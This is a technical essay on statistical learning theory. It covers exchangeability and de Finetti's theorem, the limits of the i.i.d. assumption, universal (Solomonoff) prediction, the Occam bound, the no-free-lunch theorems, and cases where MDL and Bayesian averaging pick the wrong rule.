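A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its items doesn't change its probability. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but some exchangeable sequences are not i.i.d. Suppose a box contains one coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and another that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. We pick one at random and flip it repeatedly. The probability of any list of results depends only on how many heads and tails it contains, so the flips are exchangeable. But they are not independent. The probability that the second flip is heads is 0.5, and it rises to 0.82 if the first flip was heads, because we are then probably holding the coin that favours heads.

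In the 1930s the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that all infinite exchangeable sequences of zeros and ones have this structure. For each one there is a weighting w of the possible biases θ such that

P(x₁ … xₙ) = the average, under w, of θ^(number of ones) × (1 − θ)^(number of zeros)

It is as if someone picked one coin at random at the start and then flipped it forever. Later versions of the theorem cover more general items, including labelled examples. So someone who thinks the order of the examples doesn't matter, and that there could always be more of them, reasons as if a fixed but unknown D had produced them.

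The theorem can fail for a finite sequence. Suppose an urn holds one black and one white ball, and we draw both, one at a time. The two possible orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But the colours always differ, and no mixture of coins can guarantee that, because two flips of the same coin agree with probability at least one half.

For learning from one long data set, it matters little whether the examples are i.i.d. or merely exchangeable. If a method fails with probability at most 5 per cent under every D, it also fails with probability at most 5 per cent when D is first drawn at random, because its overall failure probability is an average of its failure probabilities under each D. It is therefore enough to make the weaker assumption of exchangeability.

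De Finetti's theorem does not specify the weighting w, and the choice can greatly affect predictions. Laplace weighted all biases equally, so after n₁ ones in n symbols, the probability that the next symbol is a one is (n₁ + 1)/(n + 2). In Hutter's raven example, after 1,000 black ravens, Laplace's weighting gives a probability of only about one half that the next 1,000 are all black, and zero that all future ravens are black. If we put half the weight on "every raven is black", these probabilities become about 0.9995 and 0.999.

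Solomonoff's mixture for unordered collections combines i.i.d. distributions, as in de Finetti's theorem, with weights that depend on program length. M is not exchangeable, because it includes programs for which the order of the data matters.

### A rule that flips halfway

Suppose coin flips determine 1,000 eight-bit inputs. The label is the XOR of the second and fifth bits for the first 500 inputs, and the opposite for the rest. The order of the examples carries information, so they are not exchangeable.

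A learner that pools all 1,000 examples performs at chance. The XOR rule is right on 500 of them, and so is its opposite. The other 27 rules of the form "XOR of two positions" are also right about half the time, so the learner can hardly tell the rules apart by their training errors.

If the same learner works in rounds and always uses the rule with the lowest training error so far, it does even worse after the flip. The XOR rule that was correct before the flip has no errors after 500 items, while the other 27 rules have about 250 each. It then makes an error every round and the others make about one every two rounds, so it still has the lowest training error for nearly 500 more rounds. The learner is typically wrong on more than 400 of the last 500 inputs.

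A sequence predictor also considers the program "XOR for 500 items, then the opposite". Compared with plain XOR, this program needs a few more instructions and the number 500. Hutter gives the bound

K(n) ≤ log n + 2 log log n, up to a constant

which is about 15 bits for n = 500. If we already know that there are 1,000 items, 10 bits are enough to point to one of them. The flip therefore adds roughly 10 to 20 bits to the limit on total log loss, and the same number of mistakes to the limit for the weighted vote.

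The actual number of additional mistakes may be much smaller. Item 501 eliminates every program that predicted the XOR rule would continue, and the program that flips permanently is one of the shortest that remain. Recovery takes slightly longer with noisy labels. If one label in ten is wrong, each label after the flip adds an average of about 2.5 bits of evidence for the flipping program, so the program overcomes a 15-bit disadvantage in about six items.

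We could try to repair the pooling learner by adding the item number to each input. The labels then follow a fixed rule again, but the inputs are no longer i.i.d., because the item number always increases. Every future case has a larger number than any in the training sample.

A sequence predictor can't handle every kind of change well either. If the rule flips at 100 unpredictable places among the 1,000 items, describing those places takes about 460 bits. If a fair coin toss before each item determines whether the rule flips, no predictor can do better than chance. A sequence predictor beats pooling only when a short program can describe the changes.

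### What a test set measures

In practice, people usually estimate risk by setting aside some labelled examples, training on the rest, and counting errors on the examples they set aside. Under the i.i.d. assumption, each test example is like the flip of a coin that lands on "wrong" with a probability equal to the rule's risk. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such flips, states that for m test examples

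probability that test error and risk differ by more than ε ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

With 1,000 test examples, the test error is within about 4.3 percentage points of the risk with 95 per cent probability. This holds for simple and complicated rules alike, and for any number of possible inputs, as long as nobody used the test examples to choose the rule.

The flipped rule shows that this can fail completely without the assumption. If we train on items 1 to 400 and test on items 401 to 500, the XOR rule has a test error of zero, but it is wrong on every item from 501 to 1,000. Even a much larger test sample from before the flip would have given the same misleading result.

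Without i.i.d. inputs, it isn't obvious what a test should estimate. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) replaces risk with a fixed rule's average loss over all future inputs. For i.i.d. inputs, the two are equal with probability 1. For other inputs, the average may never converge. Suppose a rule is right about short films and wrong about long ones, and the two kinds arrive in alternating blocks, each with twice as many films as the last. The rule's share of mistakes then swings between about one third and two thirds forever. Hanneke uses the highest value the average keeps returning to, which is two thirds in this example.

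### Thresholds on a line

Whether a class of rules is learnable can also depend on the i.i.d. assumption. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and a threshold rule gives label 1 to every number that is at least a, where a is unknown to the learner.

Learning theorists measure the richness of such a class by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single number either label, but they cannot label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0.

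With i.i.d. inputs, a simple method is enough. Predict 1 for any number at least as large as the smallest number seen so far with label 1, and otherwise predict 0. This method makes a mistake only when a new number has label 1 and is smaller than all earlier numbers with label 1. Since every order of the examples is equally likely, the probability that the latest of t numbers is in that position is at most 1/t. The expected number of mistakes in n rounds is therefore at most

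1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

or about 7.5 for 1,000 rounds and 14.4 for a million. The argument uses only exchangeability. Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, cites the general version: for i.i.d. inputs and any class with finite VC dimension, some algorithm has an expected number of mistakes that grows at most in proportion to log n.

An adversary who chooses both inputs and labels can cause a mistake in every round. It first presents 1/2 and declares the learner's prediction wrong. If the true label is then 1, the threshold is at most 1/2, and the next input is 1/4. If the true label is 0, the next input is 3/4. The adversary keeps halving the interval, and some thresholds still fit all the labels after any number of rounds.

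The Littlestone dimension of a class, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988, is the number of mistakes that such an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner. It is defined using trees in which each node is an input and its two branches are the possible labels. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path fits some rule in the class. Thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, although their VC dimension is 1.

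This is consistent with the limit of K(f) mistakes, because the adversary has not committed to a rule f. After T rounds of halving, a threshold that fits the labels generally takes about T bits to describe, so the limit is also about T mistakes. If the adversary has to stick to a threshold with a short description, such as 1/2, it can cause only a few mistakes. A simplicity prior therefore gives each computable threshold its own finite limit, but no single limit holds for all of them.

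*A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (Hanneke and Wang, 2025) shows that for every random process that generates numbers, there is a learner, designed for that process, whose share of mistakes on thresholds approaches zero, but no single learner succeeds for every process. If the inputs are i.i.d., however, the simple method above works for every distribution.

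Knowing the inputs in advance can replace the i.i.d. assumption here. Thresholds can label T known numbers in only T + 1 ways, so the halving algorithm makes at most log₂(T + 1) mistakes, or at most 9 for 1,000 numbers. The adversary still picks the numbers and the labels, but it can no longer adapt the numbers to the learner's predictions.

Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning*, describe an earlier result for every class of rules with two labels when the learner knows the inputs in advance. The best possible number of mistakes over T rounds has a fixed limit if the Littlestone dimension is finite, and grows like log T if the Littlestone dimension is infinite but the VC dimension is finite. If the VC dimension is infinite, an adversary can cause a mistake in every round. Hanneke and Wang prove that the same three rates occur when there are infinitely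 many possible labels and the limit on mistakes may depend on the particular sequence.

### From total mistakes to risk

Suppose the labels contain no noise and the weighted vote runs for n rounds. Let h_t be the rule it uses in round t, which gives the vote's answer for every possible input. If the next input is an independent draw from D, the probability of a mistake in round t, given everything so far, is exactly the risk of h_t. Adding up the rounds gives

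expected sum of the risks of h₁ to hₙ = expected number of mistakes ≤ K(f)

The average risk over the n rounds is therefore at most K(f)/n in expectation. For a 20-bit rule and 1,000 examples, this is 2 per cent. A 200-bit rule for labelling films needs 10,000 films for the same bound. Because the bound is on the average, it applies to a rule picked at random from h₁ to hₙ, but not necessarily to the last one.

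The equation depends on the inputs being independent draws from D. When the eight-bit inputs are sorted by label, the weighted vote makes only one mistake in 256 rounds. It makes none in the first 128, but throughout those rounds it answers 0 on at least half of all possible inputs with label 1, so its risk on coin-flip inputs is substantial. With coin-flip inputs, a rule with a risk of one quarter would get through 128 rounds without a mistake about once in 10^16 attempts.

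The i.i.d. assumption is most valuable because it makes a long run without mistakes evidence that mistakes are rare. The Occam bound, which limits a rule's risk in terms of its length and training error, depends on the same connection between past and future examples.

### When the remaining mistakes come

Without the i.i.d. assumption, a limit on total mistakes does not determine when they occur. A predictor limited to 20 mistakes that has made 5 could make the other 15 in the next 15 rounds or spread them over the next million. Hutter acknowledges that his total bounds suit online prediction but give no guarantee for the next symbol after a fixed number of observations.

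For i.i.d. sources he does state such a guarantee, though without proof. If the true source has complexity K, the expected squared error at step n is at most a constant times K/n. A source that takes twice as many bits to describe therefore needs up to twice as many observations to reach the same error bound.

Timing is less of a problem under the i.i.d. assumption. For example, if some kind of film makes up 1 per cent of all draws, the probability that a sample of 1,000 contains none is about 0.00004. A kind missing from the sample will therefore probably be rare in future too. Without the assumption, an adversary could leave that kind out for 1,000 rounds and then present nothing else.

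M's forecasts also depend on timing in a way that an i.i.d. model rules out. Laplace believed that the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the probability that it would fail to rise the next day at 1/1,826,215. Under his model, this probability falls smoothly as the number of days grows. Hutter puts M's corresponding probability after n days at about 2^(−K(n)), which is larger when n has a short description. For n = 2^20, Laplace's rule gives about one in a million. This n can be described by its exponent, so if we ignore constants and use the bound on K(20), M gives roughly one in 370.

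We can say something about the errors still to come, even without i.i.d. data. Hutter cites a bound on the expected total of future squared errors after n symbols, which is proportional to

K(μ | data so far) + K(n)

up to a constant. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the source μ to someone who has the data. He gives the example of one picture with a complexity of a million bits that repeats forever. The ordinary total bound allows about a million errors. After one copy, however, the data contain the whole picture, and the new bound allows only a small constant number. This can greatly reduce the number of errors we should expect in future, but it still does not give their dates. Nobody can compute the two terms exactly either.

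### The price of not assuming it

If the data turn out to be i.i.d., what does a universal predictor lose by not having assumed so? In log loss, very little. If the source is computable, the regret bound already limits the excess to about K(μ) bits. If the source has d real-valued parameters, such as a coin with an uncomputable bias, the excess is about

(d/2) log n bits

because n observations typically determine a parameter only to within about 1/√n, and writing a number to that precision takes half of log n bits. For 100 parameters and a million observations, this is about 1,000 bits, or a thousandth of a bit per observation.

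Even this overstates how much M loses by not assuming that the flips are i.i.d. A statistician who knows they are i.i.d. but does not know the bias must also learn it, and loses about half of log n bits doing so. M loses at most a small constant more than a statistician who uses Laplace's mixture over all biases. If the bias is a simple number such as 1/6, Hutter's bounds imply that M eventually does better, because its excess loss stays bounded while that of Laplace's mixture keeps growing.

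If the predictor is given the inputs, knowing that the data are i.i.d. lowers its total log loss by only a constant. The assumption is useful mainly because it lets us infer the error on the next case from the total loss so far.

### Letters, stationary processes and conditional independence

Many data sets violate the i.i.d. assumption without being adversarial. In English text, "u" nearly always follows "q", so successive letters are not independent. But recognising handwritten letters is a classic application of methods that assume independence.

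*Pattern Recognition for Conditionally Independent Data* (Ryabko, 2006) explains why those methods can still work. In its model, the labels may form any sequence, random or not. Given its label, each input is drawn independently from a fixed distribution for that label. For example, a writer may choose letters in any order, as long as each "q" is an independent sample of how that writer draws a "q". The model also requires that labels have no noise and that each label make up at least some minimum share δ of the examples.

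Ryabko proves that error bounds for i.i.d. data carry over to this model if the learner is "tolerant to data", meaning that removing up to about √(n log n) examples (about 300 out of 10,000) and reordering the rest does not change its probability of error much. The bounds carry over because shuffling the examples produces something close to an i.i.d. sample. If 30 per cent of the labels are 1, the shuffled examples resemble an i.i.d. sample in which label 1 has probability 0.3. The main difference is that the number of 1-labels in a true i.i.d. sample varies by roughly √n, and adding or removing a few hundred examples can make up for this.

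This weakens the guarantee. To limit the error to ε, Ryabko's theorem requires a method with a guaranteed error of at most δε/2 on i.i.d. data. If the rarer label makes up 10 per cent of the examples (δ = 0.1) and we want an error of at most 10 per cent (ε = 0.1), we need a method with an error of at most 0.5 per cent on i.i.d. data. Ryabko applies the theorem to nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar past input, and to empirical risk minimisation.

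His model allows inputs sorted by label, provided each input is drawn at random from a fixed distribution for its label and the second label has already reached its minimum share. The model excludes the rule that flips after item 500, because inputs with label 1 then come from a different distribution.

Another common relaxation is to assume a stationary process, whose probabilities do not change over time even though successive items may depend on one another. The process is also ergodic if its long-run averages match those probabilities. Hanneke and Wang report a 2010 theorem by Terrence Adams and Andrew Nobel for stationary ergodic processes. For any class with finite VC dimension, training error converges to true error for all rules in the class at once. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so we cannot use it to work out how large a sample we need.

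### The weakest assumption on the inputs

Hanneke asks what we have to assume about the inputs if the labelling rule can be any function, subject only to a technical condition. This reverses the approach of universal prediction, which allows any inputs but favours rules with short descriptions.

In the first case, the learner trains on n examples and then has to keep its rule. Hanneke finds the exact condition under which its long-run error can approach zero as n grows, whatever the labelling function is. For any sequence of sets of inputs in which each set contains the next and no input is in all of them, the long-run share of inputs that fall in each set must approach zero along the sequence. All stationary processes meet this condition, including all i.i.d. ones. Roughly speaking, the inputs may change over time, but most of them must not keep falling in parts of the input space that earlier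 inputs never reached.

Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, with 1 appearing once, then 2 twice, 3 four times, 4 eight times and so on. The sets "at least 10", "at least 100", "at least 1,000" and so on shrink to the empty set, but nearly all inputs eventually fall into each of them, so this process fails the condition. If a learner stops training after n examples, almost all later inputs will be numbers it was not trained on, and an arbitrary function could give those numbers any labels.

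An online learner can handle the same process by memorising each number's label the first time it appears. It makes at most one mistake per new number, or about log n mistakes in n rounds. Online learning therefore needs a weaker condition. For every division of the possible inputs into countably many regions, the number of different regions visited in n rounds must grow more slowly than n. The sequence 1, 2, 3, ... fails even this condition, because every input is new.

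Hanneke proved that the online condition is necessary, but left open whether it is also sufficient and whether one online learner can succeed on every process where success is possible. Blanchard proved that the answer to both is yes. His learner copies the label of the nearest past input, but deletes any stored example that it has already used twice. Without this deletion, the nearest-neighbour method fails on some learnable processes, because one misleading example can be the nearest neighbour of arbitrarily many later inputs. On i.i.d. inputs, the method succeeds even without the deletion.

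These results are very general, but much weaker than a bound such as K(f)/n. They show that the share of mistakes approaches zero, but not how quickly, because the labelling function may be arbitrarily complicated. They are trivial for eight-bit inputs, since a learner can memorise all 256 labels.

Hanneke also proves that, when there are infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably determine from the data whether a process meets these conditions, which are the weakest under which learning is possible.

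The table lists the main assumptions roughly from weak to strong, but a later assumption does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, a computable source may change its labelling rule over time, while the second row requires a fixed rule but allows uncomputable inputs.

| Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Any computable joint source of inputs and labels | M_norm's squared errors have a limited expected total, but the limit grows with the description of the inputs |
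| Any inputs, with labels from a computable rule f | At most K(f) mistakes, which may come at any time |
| Any inputs, known in advance, and a class with finite VC dimension | The number of mistakes grows at most like log n |
| Inputs that visit few regions of any division, with any labelling function | The share of mistakes approaches zero, at no guaranteed rate (Blanchard) |
| Stationary ergodic pairs and a class with finite VC dimension | Training error approaches true error, at no guaranteed rate |
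| Inputs independent given their labels, with no label too rare | Error bounds for i.i.d. data carry over to tolerant learners in a weaker form (Ryabko) |
| An infinite exchangeable sequence of pairs | Guarantees that hold for every D also hold for the D that chance picked |
| i.i.d. pairs | Test error estimates risk, and K(f) mistakes in total become an average risk of at most K(f)/n |

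## When a simplicity prior helps generalisation

If labelled examples are i.i.d. and a short rule fits all of them, we can put an upper limit on how often that rule is likely to be wrong on new cases. This guarantee is called the Occam bound, and much of the formal argument for preferring simple rules relies on it. However, its proof shows that the bound depends little on simplicity.

### The Occam bound

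We write every rule in a self-delimiting language and let L(h) be the length of rule h in bits. If we flip a fair coin repeatedly, the flips begin with the description of h with probability 2^(−L(h)). No description is the beginning of another, so the flips can begin with at most one of them, and the probabilities add up to at most 1:

the sum of 2^(−L(h)) over all rules h ≤ 1

This is Kraft's inequality.

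If a single rule has risk greater than ε, it labels a random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. The chance that it labels all n independent examples correctly is therefore less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).

The last step combines the two. Let δ be the chance of failure that we are willing to accept, and give each rule its own threshold:

ε(h) = ( L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / n

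With this choice, e^(−ε(h)n) equals δ × 2^(−L(h)), so a rule with a risk above its threshold fits all n examples with a probability below δ × 2^(−L(h)). The chance that at least one such rule fits is no greater than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), and by Kraft's inequality this sum is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h that fits all n examples has

risk of h ≤ ( L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / n

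For a 200-bit rule and δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 141.6, so the risk is at most about 14 per cent after 1,000 examples and 1.4 per cent after 10,000. Requiring much higher confidence, with δ at one in a million, raises the limit for 1,000 examples only to about 15 per cent.

Most of the 14 per cent arises because we choose the rule after seeing the data. If we had named one rule beforehand and it then fitted all 1,000 examples, the limit would be ln(20)/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. The bound covers all rules at once, so it holds however the learner searches through them.

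A different formula applies to rules that make some errors on the sample. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, give it as

risk of h ≤ training error of h + √( ( L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / 2n )

The square root makes this bound much weaker. For the 200-bit rule and 10,000 examples, the bound allows a gap of up to 8.4 percentage points between training error and risk. Reducing that limit to 1.4 points would take about 350,000 examples.

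### Any code fixed in advance

The proof uses only one fact about the description lengths, that they satisfy Kraft's inequality, so it holds even if the rules with short descriptions are not ones anyone would call simple.

Suppose we consider only the 28 rules of the form "XOR of two positions" and give each the same prior probability, equivalent to a length of log 28, or about 4.8 bits. A rule that fits 100 examples then has a risk of at most 6.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The bound is the same if we replace the 28 rules with 28 tables that assign coin-flip labels to all 256 inputs. But if the true labels follow an XOR rule, almost certainly none of the tables will fit the examples, so the bound won't apply to any of them. The bound is therefore useful when the prior suits the target, for whatever reason.

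We have to choose the code before seeing the data. Suppose somebody looks at 100 coin-flip inputs and writes a table that stores their labels and gives 0 for every other input. Suppose they then invent a language in which this table takes 1 bit. The formula would give a risk of at most 3.7 per cent, but the true risk is about 34 per cent, because about two thirds of the possible inputs are missing from the sample and half of those have label 1.

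Sterkenburg concludes that statistical learning theory supports a preference for simple classes of rules, not for simple individual rules. A class is simple if its VC dimension is low, so that it can't fit every possible labelling of a large sample. He argues that if we want a better guarantee, we should express our assumptions as a simpler class. But the guarantee is only that the chosen rule will be close to the best one in the class, which is little use if the class is too small to contain a good rule. We therefore need prior knowledge to judge how far we can simplify the class.

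The Occam bound is consistent with this account. There are at most 2^L rules of length L, so when L is small, it is unlikely that any of them would fit the data perfectly by luck.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved results that seem to rule out any general argument for simplicity. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate these results with a person who predicts, on each of three mornings, whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method makes no errors on one history, one error on three, two errors on three and three errors on one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method therefore has an expected error rate of one half.

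The same happens with labelled examples. If a learner has seen 200 of the 256 eight-bit inputs, there are 2^56 ways to label the other 56. Averaged over all these labellings, the shortest and longest rules that fit the examples each label 28 of the 56 correctly. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert applies this to two scientists with the same set of learning algorithms. One uses cross-validation, which picks the algorithm that does best on examples held out of training. Under the theorems, we have no prior reason to prefer that scientist's result to the other's, even if the other picks the algorithm that does worst on those examples.

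These averages weight every labelling equally, which amounts to assuming that a separate coin flip determined each label. Seen labels then contain no information about unseen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nobody has motivated this assumption, and that it can be read as explicitly assuming that learning is impossible. Lattimore and Hutter also reject it in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), and propose a prior based on Kolmogorov complexity instead.

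The Occam bound still holds when labels are coin flips, but short rules almost never fit such labels, so there is rarely a rule to apply it to. There are fewer than 2^50 self-delimiting rules shorter than 50 bits, and each fits the labels of 100 different inputs with probability 2^(−100), so the chance that any of them fits is below 2^(−50). Cross-validation similarly loses its advantage, because if nothing connects seen and unseen labels, all the candidate algorithms do equally badly on new inputs.

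The theorems imply that if a preference for simplicity makes a learner more accurate on some targets, it must make it less accurate on others. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) considers the 2^128 possible labelling rules for seven-bit inputs. A learner restricted to low-complexity rules does no better than chance on average over all of them, but it beats chance when the target is simple. Suppose the learner is always right on unseen inputs for 2^20 simple targets, where guessing would be wrong half the time. For the average error over all targets to stay at one half, its average error on the remaining targets has to exceed one half by only about 2^(−109), or roughly 10^(−33).

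So the gains are concentrated on a few targets, and the loss on each of the others is too small to measure. Anyone who thinks there is even one chance in a billion that the target is simple, and otherwise has no idea what it is, should expect to gain from preferring simple targets. But the same arithmetic works for any other set of 2^20 targets, so we still need a reason to expect the target to be simple.

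Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue more narrowly that a method that takes only data as input must contain some bias, and that no such method succeeds everywhere. Many standard methods, however, take both data and a class of rules chosen by the user. We can only require these methods to do as well as possible relative to the chosen class. We can use learning theory to prove that cross-validation is better than its opposite by this standard.

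### Are real labels simple?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data give us the missing reason. They tested whether labels are compressible, using a classifier as the compressor. If a classifier p assigns probabilities to labels, we can encode n labels, for someone who already has the inputs, in at most

p's total log loss + 2 + K(p) + 2 log K(p) + a constant

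bits. For example, suppose there are 10,000 yes/no labels and a classifier with a 3,000-bit description loses 0.2 bits per label. The total is then about 5,025 bits plus the constant, compared with 10,000 for listing the labels. If the constant is small, coin-flip labels would be this compressible with a probability below 2^(−4,900).

Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of several tabular data sets and two well-known image collections. Most of the label sets compressed to far less than the length of a plain list, which is overwhelming evidence that the labels were not coin flips. They also proved a converse, that if the labels are coin flips and the data set is sufficiently large, a classifier of limited length cannot do appreciably better than guessing, even on its training examples.

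People collect labels when they suspect that the inputs determine them, so labelled data sets are not a random selection from the world. This matters little in practice, since people also use learning methods mostly on such problems. A more serious limitation is that many incompatible rules are compressible. "XOR for 500 items, then the opposite" also has a short description, and it fits the first 500 items as well as plain XOR does. Low complexity rules out the coin-flip world of the no-free-lunch theorems, but it doesn't determine which of two short rules that agree on the data is correct.

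With i.i.d. examples, the learner doesn't have to choose correctly among the short rules that fit the data. If some short rule fits the labels, the Occam bound limits the risk of every short rule that fits them, including the wrong ones. The full argument for simplicity therefore assumes both that the labels have a short description in the chosen language and that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones.

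Goldblum and colleagues also use the bound to argue that a simplicity preference can replace choosing a model by hand. They calculate that if we compare 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples, the chosen model's error on those examples is within 3.4 percentage points of its true error, with more than 99 per cent probability. (Their formula actually gives 2.4.) In another test, they fitted high-degree polynomials with a penalty that grew with the square of each term's degree, which favoured simple curves on small samples but still allowed complicated ones when there was more data. These polynomials did at least as well as low-degree ones on small samples and as unrestricted high-degree ones on large samples.

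Rathmanner and Hutter start from a weaker assumption, that the computable distributions include essentially any natural environment we could conceive of, so a mixture over all of them leaves out almost nothing. Sterkenburg replies that computability is still a restriction on the world, and a hard one to evaluate. Even if we grant it, computability alone guarantees very little at realistic sample sizes, because the bounds are useful only when the rule is short, and a computable rule might take a trillion bits to describe.

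### Simplicity or domination

M favours short programs, but that may not be why it predicts well. Sterkenburg made this point in 2016 and again in 2026, observing that the proof of convergence uses only domination, which requires M to give every computable distribution some fixed positive share of the weight. The sizes of the shares don't affect whether the forecasts converge.

He supports this with a theorem about the ways to define M. The usual definition feeds fair coin flips to a universal machine, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. We could instead use a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten. A program of ten ones would then have a weight of about 0.35, and a program of ten zeros a weight of one in ten billion, although both have the same length. Yet with suitable machines, the biased coin generates the same family of universal predictors as the fair one. The connection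 between weight and length therefore depends on how we describe these predictors.

There is a good reply on behalf of simplicity, which concerns speed. Domination guarantees that a mixture learns the rule f eventually, but the limit on its total loss is log(1/w(f)), so the size of the share determines how much data it needs. And no computable way of assigning weights can beat the weights 2^(−K) by more than a fixed factor. If w is any such assignment, then

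K(f) ≤ log(1/w(f)) + K(w) + a constant

because we can describe f by first describing w and then using the code that corresponds to it. Someone who has no idea which code suits the target therefore has a reason to choose K. It is never worse than the best code by more than the length of that code's description.

That length can still be too great for a sample to give a useful bound. Suppose an expert's notation describes the right rule in 20 bits, and describing the notation itself takes 300. After 1,000 examples, the Occam bound on the error rate is 1.7 per cent for the expert and about 22 per cent for someone who has to describe the notation as part of the rule. The universal prior would eventually reach the expert's bound, but it would need thousands more examples.

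Sterkenburg is right that domination explains why M converges and lengths explain how fast. Neither makes K special for a particular finite problem. Any prior over infinitely many rules must favour some of them, since at most 1,000 rules can each have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. We can always choose a language in which the favoured rules are short and call them "simple", so the advice to "prefer simple rules" doesn't rule out any such prior.

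### Which machine?

The choice of language matters more when data are scarce. Neth (2022) contrasts a "natural" universal machine with a "gruesome" one in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. The name refers to "grue", a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which applies to emeralds that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the next one.

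Suppose the shortest program for "zeros forever" takes 10 bits on the natural machine and the shortest for "ten zeros, then ones" takes 25, and that the gruesome machine reverses these lengths. If these are the only two candidates, then after ten zeros the natural machine gives odds of 32,768 to 1 that the next symbol is a zero, and the gruesome machine gives the same odds that it is a one. Both machines are universal, and nothing in the theory so far favours either.

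Defenders of Solomonoff prediction answer that the difference between machines disappears as data accumulate. If the eleventh symbol is a zero, it rules out the program that the gruesome machine weighted most heavily. Similar programs may replace it, but "zeros forever" is 25 bits long on that machine, so always guessing the more probable symbol leads to at most about 25 mistakes on an endless run of zeros. More generally, the forecasts from any two universal machines converge almost surely. Neth grants this for the sake of argument but notes that convergence gives us no reason to expect a green emerald rather than a grue one after finitely many observations.

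Neth's main objection is that this answer conflicts with how defenders respond when critics point out that nobody can compute M. They reply that we can approximate it, for example by running each program for a limited time. But the approximations are computable, so by Putnam's argument each assigns probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations can assign probability zero to different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they will ever agree. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that in such cases at least one of the two priors must give positive probability to the pair moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence.

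Defenders can therefore appeal to convergence or to approximation, but not to both. Neth points out that if we accepted only approximations that agree with each other in the long run, they would all rule out some of the same computable patterns in advance, and Solomonoff prediction was meant to avoid such assumptions.

If we are undecided among a fixed list of priors, we can mix them with little added loss. An equal mixture of 1,000 computable priors is itself computable, and its log loss exceeds that of the best one by at most 10 bits on any sequence. This doesn't refute Neth, since somebody has to choose the list, but it shows that the dilemma is mainly a problem for the claim to have a prior free of assumptions. Neth himself says that the dilemma raises no new problem for subjective Bayesians, who have always regarded the prior as an expression of someone's beliefs.

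Sterkenburg further argues that for any computable prediction method, we can find a universal machine and limits on computation that make the method count as an approximation of M. Approximating Solomonoff prediction therefore cannot explain why a method works. An explanation has to identify which rules the method favours and why those rules suit the data.

### When no rule in the class is right

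A prior can also fail when the best available rule is short and the examples are i.i.d. Poland and Hutter's convergence results for the minimum description length principle (MDL) assume that the model class contains the true source of the labels. Grünwald and Langford show that learning can fail without that assumption.

They construct a problem with one good rule and an infinite list of bad ones. Each input has one binary feature per rule, and each rule returns its own feature. In one version, the good rule is wrong at random 20 per cent of the time. All the bad rules correctly label the 40 per cent of examples that are easy. On the other 60 per cent, which are hard, a separate coin flip determines each bad rule's prediction, so every bad rule has a risk of 30 per cent.

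In a sample of 1,000, about 600 examples are hard. A given bad rule gets all of them right with a probability of about 2^(−600), but the list of bad rules is endless, so one of the first 2^600 or so probably gets them all right. Naming that rule takes about 600 bits, plus roughly 20 to mark where its number ends. The good rule has a very short name, but it gets about 200 labels wrong, and specifying which ones takes about 720 bits.

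| | Good rule | Luckiest bad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 20% | 30% |
| Training error | about 20% | 0 |
| Bits for the rule and its errors | about 720 | about 620 |
| Training error plus Occam penalty | about 0.26 | about 0.47 |

MDL minimises the total number of bits, so it picks the bad rule. More data doesn't help, because both totals grow in proportion to the sample, and at every sample size some new bad rule fits the data well enough by chance to have the smaller total. Grünwald and Langford prove that a full Bayesian average over the rules also remains worse than the good rule, however many examples there are. If the best rule is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the Bayesian average can be wrong about 4 per cent of the time in their construction, and its long-run share of mistakes is at most about 8 per cent in any problem.

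The method in the last row of the table succeeds. It picks the rule with the lowest sum of training error and the square-root penalty from the Occam bound, with δ set to 1/n. Grünwald and Langford prove that the risk of this rule approaches the lowest in the class. MDL favours a 620-bit rule if it saves 720 bits in encoding the errors. The Occam bound gives almost no weight to a perfect fit by a rule whose length in bits is more than half the number of examples, because with so many rules to choose from, some rule was likely to fit by luck.

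Bayesian averaging converges reliably elsewhere, but it fails here because of how the rules are turned into probability distributions. Grünwald and Langford use a standard recipe that assumes a rule has the same error rate on every input. In their problem this is false for the bad rules, which are always right on easy examples and guess on hard ones. No combination of a rule and a single error rate describes the labels correctly.

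A universal mixture would do better on this problem. A short program can copy the first 20 bad features if they all agree and otherwise use the good rule. Its risk is only about 12 per cent, because it is almost always right on easy examples. The conditional mixture over all computable labelling rules contains this program with the correct probabilities for its errors, so the mixture's forecasts converge to the truth.

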